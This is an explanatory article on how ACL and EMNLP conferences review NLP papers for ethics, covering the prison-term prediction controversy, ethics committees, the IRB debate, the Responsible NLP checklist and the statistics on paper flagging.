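# Ethics review at EMNLP and other ACL conferences: ethics committees, paper flagging and the Responsible NLP checklist

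## How ethics review began at ACL conferences, 2019 to 2021

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the ACL's are the most prominent: its annual meeting, the meetings of its regional chapters (NAACL for North America, EACL for Europe) and EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing. Since 2020 these conferences have reviewed some submissions for ethics as well as for science. Each began with its own ethics committee. They later added ethics statements and a checklist for authors, then a shared system for flagging papers, and in 2025 a rule on telling developers about weaknesses in their models before publication.

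Volunteers carry out ordinary peer review at these conferences. Reviewers score each paper without knowing the authors' names. Area chairs lead the reviewers' discussion and write a summary, senior area chairs make recommendations for a whole subject track, and program chairs make the final decisions. EMNLP 2020 had 2,633 reviewers, 196 area chairs, 33 senior area chairs and three program chairs, and accepted 752 of 3,359 papers, according to ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021). A year earlier, neither reviewers nor chairs had instructions for judging whether a paper was ethical, and a paper at EMNLP 2019 started an argument about whether they should.

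### The prison-term paper

*Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2019) presented a model that predicts how long a court will imprison a defendant. Four of the five authors worked at Gridsum, a company in Beijing. Chen and colleagues collected 238,749 criminal cases from the published records of China's Supreme People's Court, covering 157 charges and sentences of 1 to 240 months. The model takes the prosecutor's accusation and the list of charges, filters the text for passages relevant to each charge, and predicts a term in months for each charge. For the total sentence, they averaged the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, capped at 240 months.

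It beat every system the researchers compared it with but was still not very accurate. It gave the exact term for 8.9% of charges and came within 20% of the true term for 42.6%. In discussing ethics, the researchers warned that a model could learn past discrimination from its data, that details such as the amount stolen could mislead it, and that mistakes would add years to people's prison terms or free dangerous offenders. They therefore recommended restricting the system to the "Review Phase", when other judges check a presiding judge's decision, and using it as one more anonymous checker.

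Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used Chen and colleagues' paper as a case study in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*, but stressed that they did not want to shame its authors. They worked through a list of questions that other researchers had devised for documenting datasets, and most of the answers were bad. Chen and colleagues had removed first names but left surnames and places, which could be enough to identify someone from a small town or an ethnic minority. They mentioned no contact with defendants or court officials, and no ethics approval. If a court later annulled a conviction, the dataset would still record it. Leins, Lau and Baldwin thought that Chen and colleagues had noticed the risks of applying the model but missed that the data raised ethical problems of its own.

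Leins and colleagues were concerned about the application's primary use rather than dual use, the harmful reuse of research made for a legitimate purpose. They asked how much weight a judge would give the model's figure and what biases the model had learned from past sentencing decisions. They also thought it arguable that algorithms should have no part in decisions about a person's liberty.

The EMNLP 2019 call for papers covered author anonymity, double submission, originality and the truthfulness of the research, so a reviewer who objected to the paper's task or data had no rule to cite. The three authors doubted that the ACL should make itself an ethical gatekeeper, or that it had the resources to do so. They compared NLP with virology, where the Dutch government had made Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing work on a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets.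 NLP has no such outside authority. They proposed a written account of the origin and contents of every new dataset, and perhaps a structured risk assessment with every release of code or a model.

Tsarapatsanis and Aletras (2021), in *On the Ethical Limits of Natural Language Processing on Legal Text*, defended publication. Both had worked on an earlier system that predicted rulings on human rights cases, which Leins and colleagues also discuss. They argued that academic freedom is a value in its own right, which the assessment by Leins and colleagues had left out. In their view, it can be outweighed, but it creates a presumption in favour of research, so anyone who objects must show that harm is probable, not just conceivable. They saw no evidence that Chinese courts were about to adopt such a system, and the court had already put the records in the public domain. They also warned against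 imposing one region's norms, such as European privacy law, on a worldwide research community.

The point about evidence is fair, since Leins and colleagues showed that harm was possible but did not estimate how likely it was. But Tsarapatsanis and Aletras answered the objection about use as though it concerned an unforeseen application, when Chen and colleagues had themselves recommended deploying the model among judges. When authors propose a use, it seems reasonable to ask what would happen if someone adopted it, and the burden of proof that Tsarapatsanis and Aletras place on critics looks too heavy there. Their argument is stronger against objections to the dataset, because the court's decision to publish had created most of the exposure.

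### The ACM code and the first ethics committee

In March 2020, during this debate, the ACL adopted the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists. It kept the 2018 version nearly whole but reworded the section on violations to say that members who recognise a breach should consider reporting it to the ACL, which may then take "remedial action". The code's broad principles include avoiding harm, respecting privacy and not discriminating. Leins and colleagues welcomed the adoption as a first step but pointed out that the code is deliberately abstract, which leaves reviewers much to interpret.

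EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to include the code in its rules. In the *Call for Papers*, the program chairs required authors to follow the code and to discuss any ethical issues openly in the paper. They reserved the right to reject papers if authors had violated the code or had "inadequately addressed legitimate ethical concerns with their work". The second ground is broader because it lets chairs reject a paper for what it leaves out, even if the authors did nothing wrong in the research.

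The program chairs of EMNLP 2020 already had a rule when they recruited an ethics committee to apply it. In their preface to the proceedings, ACL's *2020 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2020), they thanked the committee's two chairs, Dirk Hovy and Karën Fort, and its six members for accepting an invitation "towards the end of the review period". Reviewers and area chairs had flagged papers over possible misuse, the legality of data, missing approvals for work with human participants, and suspected plagiarism. The committee assessed these papers on a very tight schedule, and authors had no chance to respond. The program chairs regretted this and advised later conferences to let authors respond.

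The counts in ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table where ethics chairs record their workload, come from Fort's personal files. Reviewers and chairs flagged 15 papers, fewer than one in 200 of those under review. Eight are listed as conditional acceptances, which hold only if the authors make stated changes, six as rejections on ethical grounds, and one as neither. The six rejections may be the committee's recommendations rather than final decisions, since the same column holds recommendations for NAACL 2021, and the EMNLP program chairs weighed the ethics assessments together with the scientific reviews. Either way, six of 15 is a high proportion. People probably flagged only the papers that alarmed them, because the conference had given them no form or guidance for flagging milder concerns.

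### NAACL 2021

Fort stayed on to chair the next committee, for NAACL in June 2021, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They had more time, having started in September 2020. In their report on the process, they describe their goals as primarily "pedagogical". They wanted authors and reviewers to learn to think about how research affects society, and they considered a punitive process counter-productive.

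The two chairs recruited 38 reviewers, and together they represented 22 countries. To protect committee members from repercussions at home, nobody reviewed a paper from the country where they worked. A month before the submission deadline, the chairs published questions and answers for authors and reviewers, with advice on new datasets, applications, identity characteristics such as gender, and experiments that need a lot of computing power. Authors could also use extra space for an optional ethics section.

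The review itself went as follows.

1. Each scientific reviewer decided whether to raise an ethics flag. The form at NAACL asked reviewers to consider this "independent of your judgement of the quality of the work", and to write down their concerns if they answered yes.
2. The ethics chairs screened the flags. They asked reviewers who had ticked the box without giving a reason to supply one or withdraw the flag, and dropped a few papers that plainly raised no issue.
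3. Two members of the committee read each remaining paper and answered three questions: whether they had concerns about the research, including how the authors did it and what the technology might do; whether they had concerns about the way the authors described it, for example in language that treats identity categories as fixed essences; and what the authors should improve.
4. In a confidential field, each member recommended accepting the paper as it stood, accepting it on conditions, or rejecting it on ethical grounds. Members who disagreed discussed the paper.
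5. The ethics chairs passed recommendations to the chairs of the main, industry and demonstration tracks, who decided.
6. Authors of conditionally accepted papers revised them, and the chairs checked the revisions before the deadline for final versions.

Reviewers flagged 156 papers: 143 of the 1,797 in the main track, nine of 128 in the industry track and four of 42 demonstrations. That is about 8% of submissions, compared with less than 0.5% at EMNLP a few months before. The increase is more likely due to a yes-or-no question on every review form than to less ethical research.

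The chairs sent all 113 papers that remained after screening to the committee, including those likely to be rejected on scientific grounds, so that their authors would get its advice too. Each paper had two reviewers, making 226 reviews in total, or about six per member. The chairs then made formal recommendations only for the 30 papers that the scientific review had not marked as "reject" or "maybe reject". They recommended 11 for acceptance as they stood, 15 for conditional acceptance and four for rejection.

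In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, NAACL's program chairs reported seven conditional acceptances, six of which made it into the conference. This count is not directly comparable with the ethics chairs' 15, which spans three tracks. The program chairs handled conditional papers only in the main track, and the ethics chairs handled those in the other two. The program chairs' slides, *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), give 13 recommendations for conditional acceptance and four for rejection. These are probably main-track figures. If so, the other two of the ethics chairs' 15 were industry papers or demonstrations, and the 13 recommendations led to seven conditional acceptances.

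According to the slides, some of the other papers failed on technical grounds. Neither set of chairs published the outcome for each paper, and the ethics chairs wrote that they did not know which papers might have failed anyway. One main-track paper certainly missed the conference after failing to satisfy its conditions, and up to four more may have failed because of their ethics. The process therefore filtered out very few papers. It may have had a larger effect on the researchers who received comments on 113 papers, but nobody measured whether they changed anything.

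### The dispute over institutional review boards

The program chairs called ethics review "highly valuable" but concluded that most of it should happen outside the conference. They would give the work to institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on human participants at US institutions and have equivalents in some other countries. An IRB reviews a study before it starts, has members from different fields, and can spend months and several rounds of questions on a protocol, while a conference committee has only a few weeks to review a finished paper. The program chairs also felt they lacked the expertise to judge whether authors had broken a website's terms of service by collecting its data, and preferred to leave that to the legal departments of authors' institutions. In their comments for NAACL, they wrote that the conference should be satisfied if an author reported that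 an institution had approved the study.

Hakkani-Tur and colleagues describe awkward cases in which the committee and the authors cited different clauses of a website's terms. In some disagreements over annotator pay or data use, the authors already had IRB approval. The program chairs partly attributed these cases to authors having no opportunity to explain themselves, a problem their predecessors at EMNLP had asked later organisers to fix.

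According to the same slides, the ethics chairs answered that an IRB decides whether research should be done, and ethics review decides whether it should be published. The program chairs thought these were essentially the same question.

Hakkani-Tur and colleagues describe the main purpose of institutional review boards (IRBs) as weighing costs and benefits for the general population as well as for participants, but US regulations give IRBs a narrower job. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research protections, quotes the rule that an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The committee wanted IRBs to consider non-participants whom a study directly endangers, but it kept that limit. In one of its examples, a study of aggression in the younger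 brothers of juvenile offenders, an IRB should consider the risk that the findings will stigmatise the families, but not whether they might lead to policies that put such families under surveillance.

By the same distinction, a US board reviewing the prison-term project could have asked about the surnames, but the prospect of judges relying on a model that is usually off by more than a fifth would have been outside its remit, as an effect of applying the results. The program chairs conceded that IRBs sometimes miss the implications of AI research, and proposed to educate them. Education cannot help much where the rules tell boards not to consider those implications. Studies of data that identify nobody do not go to an IRB at all, and SACHRP held everyone involved, including journal editors, responsible for any harm such work does to groups. In a later set of slides, *Incorporating ethical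 considerations directly in to the peer review process*, Bender adds that the people affected by language technology often do not count as "human subjects", and that researchers often skip IRB review even where it is available.

The ethics chairs' process did cover these harms. The program chairs reproduce a sample conditional acceptance letter with questions for the authors about how their technology might fail, whom the failures would hurt, and what malicious uses regulators should know about. But authors could meet those conditions by writing a better discussion without changing the system. Hakkani-Tur and colleagues observed that for some papers "one would need to re-think the research", and by the review stage it was too late to do that. The ethics chairs made a similar point in their NAACL report. They wrote that if a team had violated people's privacy when it collected its data, no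 ethics section could remedy that, and they urged researchers to consider such matters at the start of a project.

The program chairs admitted that authors without an institutional review board (IRB) are a harder case. Some countries and companies have no such boards, and some researchers have no institution. A conference that accepts institutional approval as sufficient must either reject these authors' papers, let them through without an ethics review, or review them itself. Review by a conference committee at least treats every author alike, but it gives independent researchers no help before data collection, when they would need it most.

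The program chairs suggested that the ACL run a standing review board to which such authors could apply, but wondered whether it would be worth the cost. The ACL created a standing Ethics Committee, whose first members took office in October 2021. Its tasks were to write guidelines, keep the conferences consistent with one another, explain how to report concerns and publish educational material. ACL's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) record a decision that the committee would not carry out ethics reviews or keep a pool of reviewers for conferences, and that its guidelines were "suggestions and not mandates".

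## Ethics statements and the Responsible NLP checklist, 2021 to 2026

The ACL's new ethics committee could only make suggestions, so any requirements for authors had to come from the conferences or from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which reviews papers for the conferences. Authors submit a paper to ARR in one of its cycles, receive reviews, and then commit the paper to a conference, which makes the final decision.

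Authors can write about the ethics and weaknesses of their work in an ethics statement, a limitations section and the Responsible NLP checklist. The ethics statement is optional, as the ethics section was at NAACL 2021. The limitations section was also optional until the December 2023 cycle, but ACL Rolling Review now desk-rejects papers without one, meaning it rejects them before review. Neither section counts towards the page limit. The checklist is a form that authors must complete when they submit.

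### What authors write in ethics statements

Most long papers at ACL 2021 and ACL 2022 had no ethics section. Benotti and Blackburn (2022), in *Ethics consideration sections in natural language processing papers*, searched the 572 long papers at ACL 2021 for section titles such as "Ethical Considerations" or "Broader impact statement" and found 90, or 15.7%. At ACL 2022, the count was 141 of 604, or 23.3%. They read the 90 sections from 2021 and recorded which topics each one mentioned, but did not judge how well it covered them. Benefits of the research appeared in 74% of the sections, possible harms in 52%, and harms to vulnerable groups in 23%. A fifth mentioned none of these, and most of those were what Benotti and Blackburn call disclaimers, which state that the work has no risks, that crowdworkers received fair pay, or that an IRB approved the study.

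The conference's ethics committee had reviewed 48 of the 90 papers. The sections in those papers averaged 46 lines and 69% of them discussed harms, compared with 26 lines and 43% in the rest. Benotti and Blackburn suggested that ethics review may help researchers think more deeply. The difference could also arise because reviewers presumably flag papers on riskier subjects, which have more harms to discuss, and because the committee made 28 acceptances conditional on changes. Benotti and Blackburn doubted that compulsory sections would be useful because they worried that supervisors would teach students to write a standard paragraph, as they do for acknowledgements.

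Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, found many standard paragraphs in ethics statements. They built a corpus called EthiCon by searching the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive, for section titles such as "Ethics Statement". They found 480 statements in 3,357 articles from 2022 and 1,100 in 4,691 articles from 2023. Two of the researchers sorted the statements into types and listed the concerns in each. Disclaimers were the most common type in 2023, and in both years over a third of the papers named no ethical concern. The rest mostly mentioned bias, misuse, privacy, misinformation, toxicity or environmental impact. The researchers' survey of 200 people also found worries that seldom appear in the statements, such as unemployment and the replacement of people by machines.

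### Where the checklist came from

The program chairs of NAACL 2022, Marine Carpuat, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Ivan Vladimir Meza Ruiz, developed the checklist with Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and ARR's editors. In NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the chairs explain that their predecessors had asked for papers to be flagged more consistently and earlier in the review. They did not want ethics to be an "afterthought" handled in a separate process.

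They drew on three earlier checklists. The first was the 2021 paper checklist of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dodge and colleagues devised the second, a reproducibility checklist, in 2019 to remind authors to report details of their experiments. The third, on data, came from *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021). Baldwin and Leins had also worked on the critique of the prison-term paper.

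Rogers and colleagues wanted authors to record how they had collected their data, on what legal basis, and how others could safely reuse it. They proposed printing the completed form as an appendix to the paper. They argued that IRB review was not enough, because a board helps a team plan a project, but later researchers need to see the team's reasoning before they reuse its data. They also cited a finding that fewer than 0.8% of NLP studies since 2006 had sought IRB approval. They admitted that their form would not settle what counts as fair pay or sensitive data, but they hoped a shared standard would develop faster if authors had to give reasons in public.

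Until late 2021, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) pointed authors to separate ethics and reproducibility checklists but did not collect answers. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) made the new Responsible NLP checklist compulsory from that month's deadline. In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, ACL (2023) added a question about AI writing assistants. Anna Rogers updated the checklist for the October 2024 cycle, and ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists a new form under October 2026. The questions below are from the version used for EMNLP 2025.

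### How the form works

The form has five parent questions, one for each part, and 18 subquestions.

| Part | When it applies | Subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| A | Every submission | Limitations (A1), risks (A2) |
| B | The authors used or created code, data or models | Citations, licences, intended use, personal or offensive content (B4), documentation, dataset statistics |
| C | They ran computational experiments | Model size and computing budget, experimental setup, statistics on results, software settings |
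| D | They used human annotators or participants | Instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval (D4), demographics |
| E | They used AI assistants | How they used them |

Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". If they answer "yes", they name the section of the paper that has the information. If they answer "no", they give a reason or supply what is missing. "Not applicable" needs no explanation.

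Suppose a team collects 20,000 social media posts about migrants, pays students to mark the hateful ones, trains a classifier on the labeled posts, and releases both the data and the classifier. The team would encounter the three main ethics questions as follows.

**A2: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?"** In its guidance, ACL Rolling Review tells authors to consider what happens when the technology works, when it makes mistakes, and when somebody misuses it. A government could use a working classifier to find people and punish them for their opinions. A site that relied on a faulty one might delete posts in which migrants quote the insults they receive. Someone could also use the posts to train a model that writes abuse. The team might reduce this risk by giving the data only to researchers who sign an agreement. If it discusses all this in Section 7, it answers "yes, Section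 7".

Under item **B4**, authors report whether they discussed how they checked the data for offensive content or information that identifies people, and how they protected those people. ARR accepts that offensive content can be part of the research question, so a team can keep slurs in its data. It should explain how it looked for names, phone numbers and usernames, perhaps with a script and a manual check of a sample, and how it removed them. Removing them may not be enough, because anyone can paste a post into a search engine and find who wrote it. Rogers and colleagues considered longer passages of text almost impossible to anonymise. In that case, ARR advises authors to discuss how someone might misuse the data and what they did to prevent it.

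**D4: "Was the data collection protocol approved (or determined exempt) by an ethics review board?"** D4 concerns what authors did, while most of the checklist concerns what they wrote in the paper. If the team's university has no board, the team can answer "no", explain that there is no board, and describe how it warned the students about the posts and let them stop. If a board approved the study, the team reports the approval without naming the institution, to keep the paper anonymous. ARR adds that approval does not excuse authors from discussing the effects of their work on society. In 2021, NAACL's program chairs had wanted institutional approval to be sufficient, but ARR evidently did not adopt their position.

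### What an answer costs

ARR accepts a "no" with a proper justification, for example that the authors could not find a dataset's licence, and its guidance is that "Not answering positively to a question is not grounds for rejection". But reviewers see the answers, and ARR asks them to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, so a "no" that reveals a real fault could still hurt a paper. ARR may desk-reject a submission if the checklist is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and warns that it may also do so if authors systematically leave out section numbers and reasons. "Not applicable" is the easiest answer, because authors don't have to write anything or admit to an omission.

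Since EMNLP 2025, readers have also been able to see authors' checklist answers. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) gave two reasons in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025): other researchers could see how authors had handled ethics and data, and authors might think more carefully if they knew their answers would be public. ACL 2023 had already published the checklists, modeled on the reporting summaries in the journal *Nature*, and ARR's call for papers describes the change as resuming publication. ARR announced it on 11 June 2025 to authors planning to commit papers to EMNLP, some of whom had probably already completed the form.

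### What the answers show

Researchers first studied this kind of self-reporting with the older reproducibility checklist. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, but papers with "yes" for every item fell below the trend. They suspected that some of these authors had ticked every box to get through the form, and took the lower acceptance rate as a sign that reviewers were judging the papers rather than the checklists. The general trend does not show that answering "yes" helps a paper get accepted, since careful researchers probably report more and do better work.

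Some of the "yes" answers were probably untrue. At NeurIPS 2019, authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when it included only claims that a reviewer had checked. Magnusson and colleagues also found that 650 submissions, or 14.1% of those with new data, did not describe how the authors had collected it. They recommended publishing the checklist answers to make authors more accountable.

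In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 3,214 public checklists from EMNLP 2025, with 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, the companion publication for papers accepted outside the main track. Each checklist has 23 questions, giving 73,922 responses in total. They used a language model to read the ticked boxes and comments, then checked 2,911 items from 71 papers by hand and found three errors. In the main track, 57.8% of answers were "yes", 11.3% were "no" and 30.9% were "not applicable".

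Their main conclusion is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. They count only 223 "no" answers to A2 in the main track, about 12% of its checklists, so the other 41% or so must have answered "not applicable" or left the box empty.

Not all of these authors dismissed the risks of their work. A2 is mandatory for every submission, but ARR also tells authors that it expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application. For a paper that proves something about formal grammars, "not applicable" may be an honest answer. A "no" means only that the authors did not discuss risks, but Jinnath and Zhao write as though these authors had claimed there were none. It would be fairer to say that under half of main-track authors could point to a discussion of risks in their paper, which is still a low figure for a mandatory question.

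Some papers in this group surely had risks to discuss. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for their paper on evaluating AI-generated peer reviews, Garg, Prasad and colleagues marked A2 "not applicable" and left the comment blank. Yet a conference might trust machine-written reviews too much because they score well on such an evaluation. Garg, Prasad and colleagues also marked D4 "not applicable", although they had used human annotators.

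Jinnath and Zhao also judged the reasons authors gave for answering "no". Among 2,074 main-track cases in which the parent question applied, they counted 213 empty reasons and 721 of ten words or fewer. They treated both groups, together 44.9% of the total, as failures. They acknowledge that word count is a crude measure. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example of an explanation, but at eight words it would fail their test. Garg and colleagues used 24 words to explain that they had not discussed licences because everything was public on GitHub and they had cited it. This passes, although code on GitHub can have a restrictive licence or none. Only the empty reasons, about a tenth of the total, are clear failures. They were most common for A2, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers.

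Contradictory answers are stronger evidence of carelessness. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a parent question and "yes" to one of its subquestions. The rate in Findings was 18.1%. The abstract gives a rate of 6% for all checklists, which must be wrong if the other two figures are right, because a combined rate has to lie between them. Most of the contradictions were in part B, on code, data and models. An author who denies using any of these and then says where the paper cites them has probably misread the parent question. Such mistakes suggest that authors filled in the form in a hurry, but are weak evidence of how they did their research.

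Two of the study's other criticisms are weak. Part D of the checklist applies only to research with annotators or participants, so everyone else should answer "no" or "not applicable". Jinnath and Zhao found far fewer "yes" answers there than in the rest of the form and concluded that authors neglect ethics. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare answers among the papers that did involve people. They also labelled 132 checklists problematic because the authors kept citing the same few sections, which ARR's guidance expressly allows.

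More seriously, some authors answered "yes" to A2 but cited a limitations section that covers only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao extracted the text of the cited sections but did not have time to analyse it, so they cannot say how often this happened. More than half of all answers are "yes", and nobody has checked how many are true.

The data also leaves out rejected papers, because ARR publishes only the checklists of accepted ones, so it cannot show whether poor answers reduce a paper's chances or whether reviewers had already caught the worst cases. Jinnath and Zhao conclude that the checklist does not encourage good practice, but they had no comparison group of authors who never had to complete it. The form may have prompted some researchers to anonymise a dataset or seek approval, but their published answers would look the same if they had done so without it.

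### Better forms and their limits

Jinnath and Zhao recommend three changes. The form should disable subquestions once an author answers "no" to the parent question. Authors should have to give a reason for every "no", with a minimum word count. Reviewers should look more closely at A2 when a paper does not discuss risks.

Disabling subquestions would remove the contradictions but could also lose information. Authors who wrongly answered "no" to part B would skip six questions, including B4, that many now answer anyway. It would be better to warn authors about the contradiction and let them correct either answer. Authors could easily meet a minimum word count with padding. If ARR wants more discussion of risks, it could require a reason for "not applicable" on A2, since far more authors chose that than "no". Of the three changes, only closer reading by reviewers would test whether an answer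 is any good, but it would take more of the volunteers' time.

Authors may soon put even less thought into the checklist. *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that retrieves passages from a paper and drafts the checklist answers. This could make answers more consistent and save time on questions about software settings. However, ARR calls the checklist "a point of reflection for the authors", and a researcher who accepts a drafted answer to A2 may not have thought about the question.

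In ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, members of its ethics committee write that they do not want to provide an ethics checklist, because it would give the false impression that research is ethical "provided you checked all the boxes". They would rather have authors think through their own case in an ethics section. But the same document describes the Responsible NLP checklist at length, and ACL's *Researchers* page has its own, shorter checklist.

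The two positions are compatible if the checklist only records what authors have disclosed. The hate-speech team could publish every username, say in the paper that it had chosen not to anonymise anything, and truthfully answer "yes" to B4. A reviewer would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. The committee's preferred alternative has not worked much better so far, since most authors skip the ethics section and many of the rest write a disclaimer. The committee recommends on its *Researchers* page that teams use its checklist from when they formulate their research question, while they can still change how they collect data. ARR also encourages authors to look at its form early, but only requires them to complete it at submission.

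## Flagging and ethics review under ACL Rolling Review, 2021 to 2026

Ordinary reviewers usually judge whether what authors disclose in the checklist is acceptable. They can flag a paper for a separate ethics review when they think it needs a closer look.

### Who does what

The standing ACL Ethics Committee writes the guidelines. According to the ACL's notice of its formation, it has three co-chairs, who serve for five years, and six members, who serve for three. In its first report to the ACL, the committee described the leadership of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) as autonomous and not "subordinate" to the committee. Since 2024 a separate Publication Ethics Committee has dealt with plagiarism and other misconduct. The ACL Ethics Committee's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) explain that such cases need people with time to handle them one by one.

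ARR's own ethics chairs run the reviews. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Team* page lists them as Malihe Alikhani of Northeastern University and Manuel Mager of Amazon. Each conference also appoints ethics chairs, who advise its program chairs and work with ARR's chairs on papers that may be presented there. Volunteer ethics reviewers read the papers that the chairs send them.

If the team that paid students to label hateful posts about migrants submits its paper to ARR, the area chair can flag it early in the cycle, or a reviewer can flag it while reading it in detail. Either must give a written reason, for example that the students read violent abuse and the paper mentions no support for them.

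Flagging a paper sends an email to all the ethics chairs, and one of them takes charge of it. Under the ACL's reviewing recommendations, this chair quickly checks the reason for the flag and, if in doubt, reads the abstract or looks through the paper. If the flag is mistaken, the chair can leave a note explaining why the paper does not need a full review. Otherwise the chair assigns one ethics reviewer, whereas NAACL 2021 used two. The reviewer reads the paper, its supplementary material and the checklist, and comments only on ethics.

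Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, a complete set of reviews consists of three scientific reviews, the area chair's summary and, where appropriate, an ethics review. Authors can then revise and resubmit the paper, or commit it to a conference, where the program chairs decide on it. They can therefore fix a problem before any conference decides on the paper, which they could not do at EMNLP 2020.

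Conferences can add their own steps. Under ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*, which covers ACL 2025, ethics chairs sort flagged papers within 48 hours and find two reviewers for each paper where possible. They send their recommendations to the program chairs at least 48 hours before authors hear the result, which leaves little time to go back to an ethics reviewer with a question.

Ordinary reviewers and area chairs can also recommend rejecting a paper for its ethics without involving any of these people. When an area chair did so at ACL-IJCNLP 2021, that year's annual meeting, the program chairs asked the ethics chairs for their opinion, and the ethics chairs deferred to the area chair. They explained in the ACL's table of ethics chairs' records that they did not want to set a precedent that only an ethics review can lead to a paper's rejection on ethical grounds.

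### The test for an ethical issue

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* ask reviewers to judge whether a paper has a "substantial ethical issue", defined as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms of NLP or CL [computational linguistics] research". For each issue, the reviewer should name the principle in the ACL Code of Ethics that the work violates and suggest what the authors could do about it. A reviewer who cannot find a principle should consider whether the community agrees that there is a problem.

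ARR tells reviewers not to rely on national or regional laws, because the authors may work somewhere else. If reviewers applied the laws they knew best, the outcome of a review would depend on where the reviewer lived. Tsarapatsanis and Aletras had made a similar complaint about European privacy law. National laws can also conflict with human rights. In discussing a system that would reveal people's sexuality, ARR notes that some societies outlaw being gay and suggests that the reviewer cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

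In one of ARR's examples of a bad review, the reviewer objects that the authors paid annotators less than £8.91 an hour, the UK minimum wage at the time. The reviewer cited the code, which has a principle on the quality of working life, but judged the pay by a British law that may not have applied to the annotators. ARR suggests asking instead whether the annotators received "a local living minimum wage", which depends on where they worked.

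An example of a good review concerns researchers who used an account with false information to get past a website's moderators, copied private posts, and released them with usernames and without consent. The reviewer cites two principles, on respecting privacy and on using computing resources only with authorisation, and asks the authors to document whether they had permission and how they will remove personal information before release. The review follows the guidelines exactly, but the remedy is weak. The reviewer has already established that the authors deceived the moderators and had no approval, so an honest answer about permission would only confirm this. The authors can still delete the usernames, but they can't change how they collected the data.

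Defining harm by the field's current norms stops a single reviewer from blocking a type of research that most colleagues accept, but it also lets through papers whose harms are common. If most researchers collect social media posts without asking the people who wrote them, another paper that does the same adds no risk outside the norm. Similarly, a reviewer of the prison-term paper could have pointed out that others had already published systems for predicting court rulings.

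In another of ARR's examples, a reviewer objects that a model deployed in schools in the authors' country is only 60% accurate, and tells them to withdraw it or keep a human involved at all times. ARR comments that 60% may be the state of the art and that the model may still be useful, so the reviewer should perhaps ask how the authors will deal with its weaknesses. It's reasonable to object to the reviewer's ultimatum, but the state of the art is a poor guide to whether a system is ready for schools, since a pupil whom the model misjudges is no better off if every other model is worse.

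ACL Rolling Review acknowledges that "norms evolve", and the code gives reviewers some basis for challenging a common practice. The guidelines do not specify whether the code or common practice should prevail when the two conflict. Each paper has only one ethics reviewer, so the answer probably depends on that person's impression of what is normal.

### False flags

By early 2024, many flags were wasting the ethics chairs' time. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), who were ARR's ethics chairs, wrote in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that in "a huge majority" of cases, the person flagging a paper had left the reason blank or entered something like "N/A" or "No ethical concerns". Many others had flagged papers for a missing ethics or limitations section or a badly completed checklist, none of which justifies an ethics review by itself.

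They also asked reviewers not to flag a paper just because it has a problem with copyright, consent or transparency. A reviewer who finds such a problem can ask the authors to fix it, and should flag the paper only if some aspect needs a deeper look. This saves work, but it is hard to reconcile with ARR's guidelines for ethics reviewers, which list failure to obtain informed consent as an ethical issue. It also relies on a reviewer who may not check that the problem was fixed, whereas a conference can make acceptance conditional on a correction.

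Alikhani and Prabhakaran listed types of paper that reviewers wrongly assumed always need an ethics review: papers that use data, employ human annotators, deal with sensitive topics, concern high-stakes fields such as medicine, education or law, or study the ethics of NLP. In each case, they wanted reviewers to look for a specific concern. Using student annotators would not justify flagging the hate-speech paper, but its content might, because the guidelines list hate speech as potentially traumatising for annotators and an ethics reviewer could check what the team did to protect them.

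For high-stakes fields such as "criminality prediction", Alikhani and Prabhakaran accept papers without a full review if the researchers followed regulations, took the necessary precautions and described them in the paper. The reviewer therefore has to judge which precautions were necessary before deciding that no specialist needs to see the paper. A reviewer who knows little about courts might have been satisfied with the prison-term paper's advice to use the model only as an extra check on judges.

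### What the counts show

The ACL's table has figures for these conferences since 2021, among others.

| Conference | Flagged | Reviewed | Conditionally accepted | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACL-IJCNLP 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | 150 | 44 | 15 | 0 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | 369 | 73 | 47 | Not given |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
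| EACL 2026 | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

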